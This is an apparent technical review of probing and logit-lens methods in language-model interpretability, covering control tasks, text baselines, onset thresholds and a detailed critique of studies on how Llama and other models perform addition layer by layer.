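On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, an accuracy of 0.80 becomes 0.60 for a balanced two-way label, where chance is 0.50, but 0.78 for a balanced ten-way label such as a digit, where chance is 0.10. If one value is more common than the others, chance is the accuracy of always guessing that value. Taking position in the text into account can raise it further. In one task in *Refit the Probe* (2026), where the label is one of the six possible arrangements of three objects, this raises the baseline from 16.7% to 17.7%.

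Researchers often reduce a curve to its *onset layer*, the first layer at which accuracy reaches some threshold. The result can depend on the threshold chosen. The accuracies below are invented examples for two balanced binary labels in an eight-layer model.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label A | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
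| Label B | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 90%, A's onset is at layer 3 and B's is at layer 5. Raising the threshold to 95% moves A's onset to layer 8 but B's only to layer 6, which reverses their order. The flatter a curve is near the threshold, the more its onset shifts when the threshold changes.

The same reversal appears in Choo and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Source reaches 90% at layer 1 but 95% only at layer 10, whereas World Effect reaches both thresholds at layer 5. A paper could therefore report either order, depending on which threshold it used. These onsets also depend on small differences in score. Source scored 94.4% at layer 7 and 96.3% at layer 10, a difference of three requests in a validation set of 160. An order of onsets deserves attention only if it holds across a range of thresholds and when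 the examples are resampled.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

Suppose a hidden state holds two numbers that the model hasn't yet added. A probe with hidden layers of its own could learn to add them, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had computed the sum. A linear probe is much less able to do the addition itself, which is the main reason to prefer one.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure the problem. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018 that predates most transformers and has two main layers. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. If "dog" drew "adverb", it was an adverb in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only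 get them right by recognising the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang called this a *control task*, and defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task but also 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way of regularizing probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

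The control task also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy came from word identity, which is easier to read close to the input. When probe accuracy is plotted by layer, a high score in the early layers may therefore mean only that the words are still easy to recognise there.

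### Criticism of control tasks

Belinkov (2021) reviewed the approach in *Probing Classifiers* and pointed out that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model. A score of 87.8% means little without a lower bound, such as the score of a probe on a randomised model, and an upper bound, such as human performance. Belinkov also noted that control tasks suit labels for single words, and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence.

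*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it has one fixed label in a control task, so the best possible solution is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy depends only on the probe. Its prompt-based method scored 74.5% on the control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. This objection seems right, because a probe can't memorise a word's label without first recognising the word, and some hidden states make that easier than others. Low selectivity is therefore ambiguous, and Barez and colleagues interpret it as leaving open whether the probe used the property or something correlated with it.

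Later researchers kept the idea but changed what they randomised. *Refit the Probe* swapped the labels of whole sequences, which preserves any pattern that comes from position, and repeated this ten times with models from three training seeds. The control probes stayed at the baseline at every layer, while most real probes came close to 100%. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a chain of thought will recover the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26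 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

Other proposals replace accuracy with a different measure. One counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, so a label that takes a complicated probe to extract requires more bits. Another, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) includes in its short history of the field, measures how much a hidden state adds to a baseline for a given class of probes. This measure is especially useful for a curve over depth, because the embeddings can serve as the baseline.

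### Labels that the words give away

A random-label control doesn't show whether a probe relies on vocabulary. If harmful requests in a dataset tend to contain "bomb" and harmless ones don't, a probe can separate them without any information about harm, and its accuracy will still fall to chance when the labels are shuffled. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the text alone addresses this problem.

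Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes that detect malicious prompts on familiar and unfamiliar data and compared them with a simple classifier based on word counts. On familiar data, the probes scored above 98%, but the word-count classifier usually scored above 95%. On two collections of malicious prompts that the probes hadn't seen, they missed more than half. They also tended to flag harmless sentences with the same structure as harmful ones, such as a request for instructions on making bread rather than a bomb.

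A text baseline can also show that a probe finds more than the baseline does. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks the kinds of thinking a question requires. Probes reached 90% accuracy, against 73% for a classifier on weighted word counts and 62% for one on sentence embeddings. These results support the paper's conclusion that vocabulary doesn't fully explain the probes' accuracy. But chance is 16.7%, so word counts alone achieve about three-quarters of the probes' advantage over guessing.

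*Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has already seen a benchmark, requires both a random-label task and the strongest text classifier the researcher can build. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise combines shuffled labels with a classifier on character sequences. It also trains a probe on each hidden state randomly compressed to 64 numbers, but warns that this isn't a chance baseline, because the compressed state still carries some of the original information. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, splits the data by word so that no word appears in both training and test data and memorised words can't help the probe.

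### Too many layers and positions

A researcher who trains a probe at every layer of a 32-layer model has 32 chances to get a good result by luck. Suppose every probe is useless and the test set has 160 balanced examples. Each probe will score 50% on average, but the best of the 32 will score about 58% if their errors are independent. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. Probing ten token positions at each layer raises the number of probes to 320.

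*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study that seemed to find responses to social scenes in a dead salmon, because the standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper gives a similar demonstration with BERT, an older language model, using random weights instead of trained ones. Some of the model's internal activity still correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at the usual significance level, and a probe did better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes such weak correlations, but it doesn't help when a probe is far better than guessing and no better than a probe on a random network. The paper therefore recommends testing against random networks too.

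The simplest protection is to choose the layer and position on validation data and then use the test set once. Choo and colleagues chose layers this way. When the result is the whole curve across layers, a researcher can fix the position in advance and show the uncertainty at each layer.

### A curve that starts high

Choo and colleagues' probes are already accurate at layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B. Validation accuracy at that layer is 90.0% for Source, 86.9% for World Effect and 92.5% for Transformation, the label for whether a request needs calculation or comparison. All three peak at 99.4%. The corrected score for Source is 0.80 at layer 1 and rises by only 0.19 over the next thirteen layers.

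The chosen position holds the last token of the chat prompt, which is the same formatting token whatever the request, so a probe on its embedding can't distinguish one request from another. By layer 1, attention has added information from the other positions, which held only single-token embeddings when attention read them. The result is probably close to a weighted list of the words in the request, which may be nearly enough to predict these labels.

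The baselines are consistent with this explanation. Choo and colleagues trained one classifier on words and word pairs, a second on those plus character sequences, and a third on sentence embeddings from a separate model. These classifiers got all three labels right for 83% to 86% of the test requests, compared with 92.5% to 94.8% for the probes on the four models. The probes' lead grew on the misleading requests, where they got all three labels right for 58% to 62% and the text classifiers for 36% to 39%. One of these requests mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists, so the wording suggests a live lookup although the answer is in the prompt. The probes seem to detect something that the text classifiers miss, but their accuracy fell by 30 points or more on the misleading requests, which suggests that they also depend on wording.

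But these tests used only the best layers, and the baselines include neither a control task nor a random network. Accuracy may rise from layer 1 to layer 14 because the model processes the request further, or only because the same information about words becomes easier to separate. Testing the probes at every layer on the misleading requests would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy on those requests rose steeply with depth while accuracy on ordinary requests stayed flat, the case for further processing would be much stronger.

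### Decodable and used

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the label can be decoded. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that separates true from false statements with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and infers that the model "is determining the truth of a statement" by that layer. The accuracy doesn't establish this, because the probe may be relying on something else the model represents that correlates with truth, such as how familiar a statement is, and later layers may not use the information.

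Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where some property never varied, so it was no use for the task. Probes could recover the property anyway. A model can also fail at a task even when a probe finds relevant information. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested Gemma-2-9B on strings of nested brackets. A probe recovered the depth of nesting with 82% accuracy, but the model solved none of the problems. The exact accuracy is uncertain because it comes from a single split with one random seed.

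Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found a similar gap within one calculation. Their three-layer model works through six internal steps without writing any text, and both a probe and the logit lens could read an intermediate value at all six. But when they corrupted an input and patched in hidden states from a correct run, patching the early steps restored the answer, while patching the later ones didn't restore it at all, although the value was just as readable there. Only this kind of intervention can establish that a model uses a value, and Choo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't attempt one.

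### When to use a probe and when to use a lens

A probe is a better choice than the logit lens when the information has no token of its own. Examples include the truth of a statement, the depth of nested brackets, and one digit of a sum that the model writes as a single token. A probe can also work at early layers where the logit lens gives nonsense.

The lens is better for questions about the model's output, such as at which layer "Rome" overtakes "Italy". A probe for the correct city might succeed at layer 8 even if the model is about to answer "Paris", because the probe is trained to predict the correct label, not the model's answer. The lens also needs no labelled data and can reveal words that nobody thought to look for. A probe can find only what the researcher defined in advance, which Belinkov lists among the method's basic limits.

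Failures of either method are hard to interpret. As *Excess Separability* notes, a failed linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the chosen point. The information could be at another token position, or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

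## A worked case of addition in Llama 3 8B

Addition suits layer-by-layer reading because every intermediate value, such as a carry or a digit of the sum, has a known correct value. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes for several of these values in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with 32 layers, and used the logit lens to see at which layer the answer appeared. The structure of the formula became readable first, followed in deeper layers by the sums and carries, then the digits of the result, and finally the output token. The appendix gives the labels and dataset sizes in enough detail to check which parts of this order are well supported.

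### The experiments

Each prompt has the form "Calculate: 66+75 = ", with a space at the end. Yan reads the hidden state at that space, the last token position, where the model predicts the start of its answer. L0 is the embedding and L1 to L32 are the states after each layer, so each prompt gives 33 vectors. The L0 vector is the same for every prompt because they all end with the same space, so a probe on L0 can do no better than chance.

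Each probe is one linear layer with a softmax. Yan trained it for 10 passes through 80% of the examples, kept the version with the best validation accuracy, and tested that version on the other 20%. The results are averages over five runs, with random seeds 42 to 46. The appendix describes only a training set and a test set, so it isn't clear which data Yan used for validation. If it was the test set, the accuracies are slightly too high.

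| Reading | Classes | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula structure: a+b, b+a or a+a, where a is larger than b | 3 | About 10,000 | Peaks near L10 on two-digit numbers and L14 on four-digit numbers |
| Sum, within one of five ranges such as 500–509 | 10 | 400 per class | Sharp rise at L16–L19, then a plateau |
| Carry out of the ones, tens or hundreds place | 2 | 1,000 per place | Rises from about L14, close to its ceiling by L19 |
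| Ones, tens and hundreds digits of the result | 10 | 1,000 in all | Plateau after about L28 |
| Correct answer token, by logit lens | – | 1,000 | First reaches the top at L23–L32, most often at L29 |

The model answers 99.8% of three-digit additions correctly, so these readings mostly come from correct calculations. Accuracy falls to 84.6% with six-digit numbers. Yan tested several models and chose this one because its probe signals were the clearest, although two models tuned for mathematics were more accurate, so the stages may look neater here than in a typical model. Yan reports that the stages occur in largely the same order in three other models of similar size, at somewhat different depths.

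### Whether the answer is one token

The diagram in Yan's paper shows "141" as a single token, although Yan describes the token tracked by the logit lens as the first digit of the sum. Two other papers support the diagram. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama3-8B treats each number up to 1,000 as one token. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives the range as 0 to 999 for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

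All 1,000 problems in the logit lens test have three-digit sums. Each sum is a single token, so the lens was tracking the complete answer, and the model has to determine all three digits before it outputs any of them. Yan describes the last stage as the point where the model's states align with the generation of a sequence, but in these problems the answer is only one token long.

The correct token first reached the top rank at L29 in 22.3% of problems and at L30 in another 21.0%. In more than half of the problems, it had reached the top rank by L28. Yan recorded the first layer at which the token ranked first without requiring it to stay there, so these are not quite settling layers. The paper's formula for the lens also omits the final normalisation. If the code does the same, some ranks could differ from those of a standard logit lens.

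### What the formula and sum probes measure

All three classes in the formula task consist of a number, a plus sign and another number. They differ only in whether the first number is larger than, smaller than or equal to the second. The probe therefore tests a comparison of size, which addition doesn't require, since 66+75 and 75+66 have the same sum. High accuracy at L10 shows that the relative size of the two numbers is readable by that layer, but not that the model has computed the structure of the formula as a first step towards adding.

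In the formula dataset, Yan lists 5,000 random examples with the larger number first, but only 4,005 such pairs of two-digit numbers exist, so the sample must contain repeats. This seems to contradict the paper's statement that it removes near-duplicates. The equal class has only 72 training examples, so always guessing one of the other two classes would score about 50% on data with the same mix, rather than the 33% given as chance. The tests on three- and four-digit numbers are more convincing because none of their examples can appear in the two-digit training set.

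The sum task matters more for the claimed order. According to the appendix, its probes predict the exact sum, so the ten classes for the range 500–509 are the individual values from 500 to 509. Each of the five ranges is a separate ten-way task. The main text says instead that the probes sort problems into ranges such as 500–509, which sounds like an estimate of the sum's size.

Within one range, the hundreds and tens digits never change, so the label is effectively the ones digit, which doesn't depend on any carry. In 66+75, the ones digits 6 and 5 determine that the answer ends in 1. The rise at L16 to L19 therefore shows when the ones digit becomes readable, and it would look the same if the model had not yet handled any carries.

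### Whether the digits come after the sum

The ones digit is readable with the sum probes by about L19, but with the digit probes it reaches its plateau only after about L28. Both results come from the same model and token position, so the difference must come from the tasks.

One likely cause is the amount of data. For each range, the sum probe has 4,000 examples, with 3,200 for training, or 320 per class. The digit probes have 1,000 problems in total, with 800 for training, or about 80 per digit. With so few training examples, a probe can easily fit patterns that don't carry over to new problems, so it may need a much stronger signal to do well on the test set. The digit probes also have to recognise a final 1 in 141, 371 and 921 alike, while each sum probe covers only one combination of hundreds and tens digits.

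The logit lens gives another reason for doubt. By layer 27, the correct token already ranked first in about 46% of problems. That token contains all three digits, so in those problems the full answer was ready for output before the end of the stage in which the digits supposedly form.

Nikankin and colleagues independently trained linear probes on Llama3-8B, the base version of the model, to identify the whole answer from 1,000 possible numbers. The probes succeeded at the last position from layer 16 onwards. Identifying the whole answer also identifies its digits, so the digits should be readable about twelve layers before Yan's plateau. The comparison isn't exact, because these prompts had no introductory word, covered all four arithmetic operations and included only problems that the model got right. However, these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

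The order of stages two and three may therefore come entirely from the design of the tasks. A fairer test would give every probe the same problems and the same number of training examples per class. It would also repeat the measurement with more data to see whether the digit curve moves to earlier layers, and include a control task or an untrained network, since Yan compares the probes only with chance.

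The two studies agree that the answer becomes readable to a probe somewhere between layers 16 and 19, probably because the model calculates it there. The last digit of a sum isn't a weighted sum of the operands' last digits (6+3 ends in 9, but 6+5 ends in 1), so a linear probe can't easily get it from two numbers that the model hasn't yet combined. Nikankin and colleagues also probed the other token positions and could not extract the answer accurately from any of them, so it's unlikely that attention copied a finished result from one of them. The logit lens doesn't rank the correct token first until layer 23 at the earliest, so for at least four layers a probe can read an answer that the logit lens misses.

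### How precise the layer numbers are

In the first version of the paper, Yan reported that the correct token most often reached the top at layer 30, in 45.4% of problems, but the analysis section gave the peak as layer 28. The published version gives the peak as layer 29, with 22.3% of problems, in its results and as layer 30 in its analysis. Layer 29 leads layer 30 by only about 12 problems in 1,000.

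Counting the layers differently could move a peak by one layer, but it couldn't halve the share of problems at the peak. The model's overall accuracy on additions of one to six digits also fell between the versions, from 97.3% to 93.6%, so other parts of the set-up had probably changed too. In both versions, the correct token first appears at layer 23 or later, so it is safe to place this in roughly the last third of the stack, but not to treat L29 as a fixed property of the model.

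The results on other operations changed more between versions. Yan tested whether a probe trained on the hundreds digit of sums could also read the hundreds digit of differences and products. In the published version, its accuracy peaks at about 0.9 for subtraction and 0.8 for multiplication, or about 0.89 and 0.78 after correcting for chance (0.10). Yan suggests that subtraction shares more of its number representations with addition than multiplication does. But in the first version, Yan reported the opposite order, with 0.6 to 0.7 for subtraction and above 0.8 for multiplication, yet still called subtraction the stronger in the discussion. The evidence for any ranking of the two operations is therefore weak.

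The finding that the probe transfers at all is more reliable, since it holds in both versions. Yan takes it as a sign of a shared numerical representation. This may be right, but near the final layer the model has to produce the token "141" in the same way for 66+75 and 200−59, because the unembedding matrix is the same. A probe that reads the hundreds digit from the state's alignment with output tokens would therefore transfer even without a shared method of calculation. Transfer around L19, before the logit lens can read the answer, would be much stronger evidence for Yan's interpretation.

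### Computation or memory

Yan concludes that the model performs a structured, "computation-like" process rather than relying mainly on memorised answers. But in the limitations section, Yan says that the probes and the lens don't prove that the model uses the decoded values or follows a procedure for carrying, and leaves interventions to future work.

The caution is justified because the order of the readings is weak evidence against memorisation. A model that looked up "66+75" in a table would also have to register the operands, then find the answer, then prepare the output. Readable carries also don't show that the model uses carrying to add. The operands and the sum together determine every carry, and in these data the carries become fully readable at about the same depth as the ones digit. After L19 or L20, the accuracy of the hundreds-carry probe drops noticeably before recovering a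 little. Yan suggests that later layers partly obscure the carry once the model has used it, but a carry that the model never used could fade in the same way.

Yan's digit probes also provide some evidence that the model doesn't use the written method taught in schools, which works from right to left. A model that followed this method one layer at a time would finish the ones digit first, then the tens and then the hundreds, but the curves for all three digits rise in much the same way. The problems with those probes limit what this can prove.

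The model's performance is a better argument against pure memorisation, because there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and it seems unlikely that the model saw each one often enough to memorise its sum. Its performance doesn't show what kind of calculation it does, but several studies have proposed answers.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues argue that Llama3-8B uses neither a general algorithm nor a table of memorised answers for arithmetic. They measured how much each attention head or feed-forward network mattered by replacing its output on one arithmetic prompt with its output from a different prompt, then recording the change in the answer's probability. A few attention heads bring the operands and the operator to the last position, and the feed-forward networks in the middle and late layers do most of the remaining computation. When the researchers replaced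 the outputs of all other components with average values, these components still accounted for 96% of the model's performance. Within the middle and late feed-forward networks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One in layer 24 is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. The answer comes from the combined effects of many neurons, not from any single one. For example, a hypothetical neuron for sums between 135 and 150 and another for sums ending in 1 would together favour 141 over every other number.

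On this account, the answer becomes readable from layer 16 because the feed-forward networks there begin to add these small contributions. The account doesn't require one layer that computes carries or a later one that separates the digits. The classification of neurons is fairly loose, however. The researchers first defined the types of heuristic by looking at activation patterns, then assigned a neuron to a type if the prompts that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts that fit the heuristic. By this standard, 91% of the most important neurons counted as heuristics. The finding that a small set of neurons produces the answer is therefore better supported than the description of any one neuron.

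### Waves and clocks

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe a more regular mechanism in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned the 48-layer version of GPT-2 on sums of numbers up to 260 and found that its logits over the possible answers look like a combination of waves. Waves with a long period raise the logits of numbers of about the right size. Waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 raise the logits of numbers with the right remainder when divided by the period, and so the right last digit.

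A small example shows how the waves combine. Suppose the answer is 141 and each candidate n gets the score

score(n) = Σ cos(2π(n − 141) / T), with the sum running over the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 141 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 151 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
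| 191 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |

The short waves easily separate 141 from 140, but only the long wave separates it from 151. If the long wave is weak, the most likely mistakes are therefore off by a multiple of 10. 241 would tie with 141 even on the long wave, so a real model also needs a longer wave or some other measure of size.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering waves out of the model. Removing the long waves from the feed-forward networks cut accuracy from 99.7% to 35.9%, and the wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100 with the right last digit. Removing the short waves from the attention layers cut accuracy to 78.4%, with errors smaller than 6. These interventions show that the fine-tuned model uses both long and short waves. The evidence for models without fine-tuning is less direct. GPT-J and Phi-2, two open models given four worked examples in the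 prompt, had similar wave patterns in their logits, and most of their errors were multiples of 10.

The same study applied the logit lens to GPT-2 and found that, between layers 20 and 30, the top token was rarely the exact answer but often within 10 of it. For Llama, Yan recorded only when the exact answer reached the top, so an earlier layer that ranked 140 first would count the same as one that produced nonsense. Measuring how far Llama's top number is from the answer could reveal progress that the published histogram misses.

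Kantamneni and Tegmark explain how a model might add two numbers. They describe each number as a point on a generalised helix, with one coordinate that grows with the number and a cosine and sine pair for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair works like the hand of a clock. To add 66 and 75 on the clock with period 10, the model would add the angles for 6 and 5. This takes the hand to 11, which is the same position as 1, the last digit of 141. The same method on the clock with period 100 gives 41, and neither calculation has a separate step for carrying.

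To check whether the model uses this helix, they ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, then replaced the hidden state over that number with the helix point for the original one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real state and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. The helix did less well on some other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, so it probably isn't a complete description of how the model represents numbers.

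The researchers also found stages in GPT-J, and patching experiments support these stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the operands to the last position. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 form the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. This resembles Yan's results with the second and third stages merged. In Llama 3.1 8B, the state at the last position also fits a helix for the sum, but the researchers worked out the roles of individual layers only for GPT-J.

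The heuristic and Fourier accounts are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 1 implements a simple heuristic, and its response also has a period of 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept the Fourier findings as part of a more complex mechanism. The main disagreement is whether the neurons together carry out one regular procedure, such as adding angles, or just combine many partial rules. Yan's probe curves can't distinguish these mechanisms, because either could make the answer readable from about layer 16.

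### A continuous carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, question whether a carry is a yes-or-no value inside the model at all. They studied Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model that writes each digit as its own token, on sums of three ten-digit numbers. For each digit of the answer, they define a carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. In 123+392+136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11, so the potential Φ at the hundreds place is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

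Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with random noise and then rounds the estimate down. If so, errors should be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare when it is about halfway between two. The measured error rates followed this pattern, and the fitted curve explained 80% of their variation. At the digit position the researchers examined most closely, 93% of the model's errors were off by exactly one.

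Their evidence that the model uses this quantity is weaker. They pushed final-layer states in the direction from the typical state for one digit to the typical state for the next, and the output changed after a smaller push in cases close to the boundary. But at the final layer, the typical states for outputs 4 and 5 differ largely in which digit the model is about to write, so pushing a state from one towards the other would change the output whether or not the direction represents a carry.

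Wen and colleagues trained probes at every layer for the column sum, the correct digit and the carry potential, among other values. The probes could barely read these three values in the early and middle layers, then improved suddenly at layer 24. This shows that sums, carries and digits can become readable together when every probe uses the same dataset. It doesn't refute Yan's order in Llama, because these probes had hidden layers and the model and task were different.

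The continuous account suggests another test for Llama. In 149+250, the carry potential at the hundreds place is 0.99, so there is no carry and the answer is 399. In 149+251, it is 1.00, so there is a carry and the answer is 400. Few random problems are this close, so a carry probe tested on them could score nearly 100% even if the model's carry signal is ambiguous in most of the close cases. Sorting the probe's errors by carry potential would show whether they cluster near whole numbers. Wen and colleagues expect the signal to be harder to separate in models like Llama, which put several digits in one token.

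## Which stages appear across models and tasks

Yan's stages come from one kind of problem, mostly in one model. Other researchers have looked for stages in encyclopedia text, multiple-choice questions, computer code and family stories, using models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Most find that early, middle and late layers do different work. They disagree about how many stages there are, where the boundaries lie, and whether a model uses more of its layers on harder problems.

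### Four stages

An influential account comes from *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* by Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), who skipped layers and swapped neighbouring ones. As Csordás, Manning and Potts recount in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), models coped well with both changes except at the first and last layers. Lad and colleagues divided the stack into four stages, which Curth, Lawrence and colleagues summarise in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (2026):

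1. Detokenization, in which the first layers join tokens into words and phrases.
2. Feature engineering, which builds up information about the text.
3. Prediction ensembling, which combines this information into candidates for the next token.
4. Residual sharpening, which suppresses irrelevant features and finalises the prediction.

Swapping two neighbouring layers does little harm, which suggests that neither depends much on the other's output. These stages therefore seem to be regions of the stack rather than fixed sequences of steps like the one Yan proposed for addition.

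### Common words first

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe a simpler sequence, which they call guess-then-refine. They cut off passages from English Wikipedia at random points, gave them to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, and used the tuned lens to find the top token after every layer. They sorted these top tokens by how common they are in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text. At layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B, they made up more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with about a third at the final layer.

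Gupta and colleagues estimate that roughly 60–80% of these early predictions change by the final layer. When Pythia's top token at layer 1 was outside the 1,000 most common, the final prediction was almost always a different token. Their explanation is that early layers have little information about the context, so the best available guess is a common word.

However, this guess may come from the lens rather than the model. The tuned lens is trained to match the final output as closely as possible. If the state at layer 1 held nothing useful, its best match would be to give every token its average probability, and the same common token would always come first. The plain logit lens doesn't show this pattern. Most of its top tokens at early layers are outside the 1,000 most common, although Gupta and colleagues reasonably point out that it decodes early layers badly.

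They tested the tuned lens for bias in two ways. First, they found that it gives common tokens about the same average probability as the final layer does, but a lens that only predicted average token frequencies would also pass this test. Second, and more convincingly, they retrained it with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. But they changed the weight of only one token, and the lens applies the same matrix and constant to the whole vocabulary, so what it learns from other common words may also raise "the". Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's early advantage in Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from its constant alone, which also suggests that the lens relies on average frequencies. It seems safest to conclude that early states contain little about the next word, and to leave open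 whether the model itself favors common words.

In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top of the lens's ranking at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence that easier tokens need fewer layers, but here too, a lens that ranks "the" first by default will be right early whenever the answer is "the".

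Their results on facts are harder to explain this way, because names are not among the most common tokens. When Pythia-6.9B correctly gave a three-token answer, the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Once the model has written "New York", "City" is easy to predict. The first token of a longer answer also became the top prediction later, at about layer 25, than a one-token answer, at about layer 15. This difference disappeared when the models recalled a wrong fact, so it may not apply to longer answers in general.

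Gupta and colleagues also propose two stages for questions with a fixed set of answers. Their tests included MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions with answers A to D, and a task that asks whether a text is positive or negative. In the first half of the layers, the valid answers rose to the top ranks. In the second half, their order changed until the model settled on one. To check this without a lens, they copied the hidden state at the answer position from a sentiment question into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one.

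This experiment shows that the model has fixed the type of answer by a certain depth. It doesn't show that the model gathers the options before choosing one, because the result would be the same if it did both at once. Copying the state from another MMLU question with a different answer would distinguish these two possibilities. The lens-based estimate of the boundary matched the copying results in three of the models but not in Llama3-8B, where "neutral" stayed among the top tokens even though it wasn't one of the options.

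### Counting the candidates

Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Lens*, reduce each layer to a single number, the entropy of its logit lens distribution, and study how it changes from one layer to the next:

ΔH(l) = H(l) − H(l−1)

They call a rise in entropy *expansion*, because more tokens become candidates, and a fall *pruning*. To justify these names, they counted the candidates at each layer, defined as the smallest set of tokens with a combined probability above 60%. In four Llama and Gemma models, changes in entropy and changes in this count had rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.88.

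Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.76 bits and there are two candidates. If the next layer changes the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 1.36 bits and one candidate remains, so the layer has pruned one candidate. If the layer after that gives the 0.7 to a different token, the entropy stays at 1.36 bits, so it doesn't show that the only candidate has been replaced. Such complete swaps are probably uncommon, because Ali and colleagues found that neighbouring layers share many of their candidates.

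One study compared the entropy curves of 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with up to 9 billion parameters. It used a blank prompt and averaged the curves over several generated tokens. The curves grouped by family rather than by size. In GPT models, entropy started high and gradually fell. In Llama models, it started low, rose and stayed high for a long stretch, then fell at the end. Within a family, the curves of small and large models lined up when plotted against relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the stack.

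Differences between model families may come from the lens. The logit lens works well on GPT-2 at early layers and poorly on several other models. The low entropy in early Llama layers could mean that the model has few candidates, or only that its states lie close to a few rows of the unembedding matrix. Gupta and colleagues' tuned-lens results support the second explanation, since a lens fitted to Llama3-8B's early layers produces mostly common words and shows no sign of an early commitment. Ali and colleagues also tested the effect of skipping layers, which depends less on how the entropy curves are interpreted. According to the abstract of *Entropy-Lens*, skipping the layers with the largest expansion usually reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions more than skipping those with the largest pruning.

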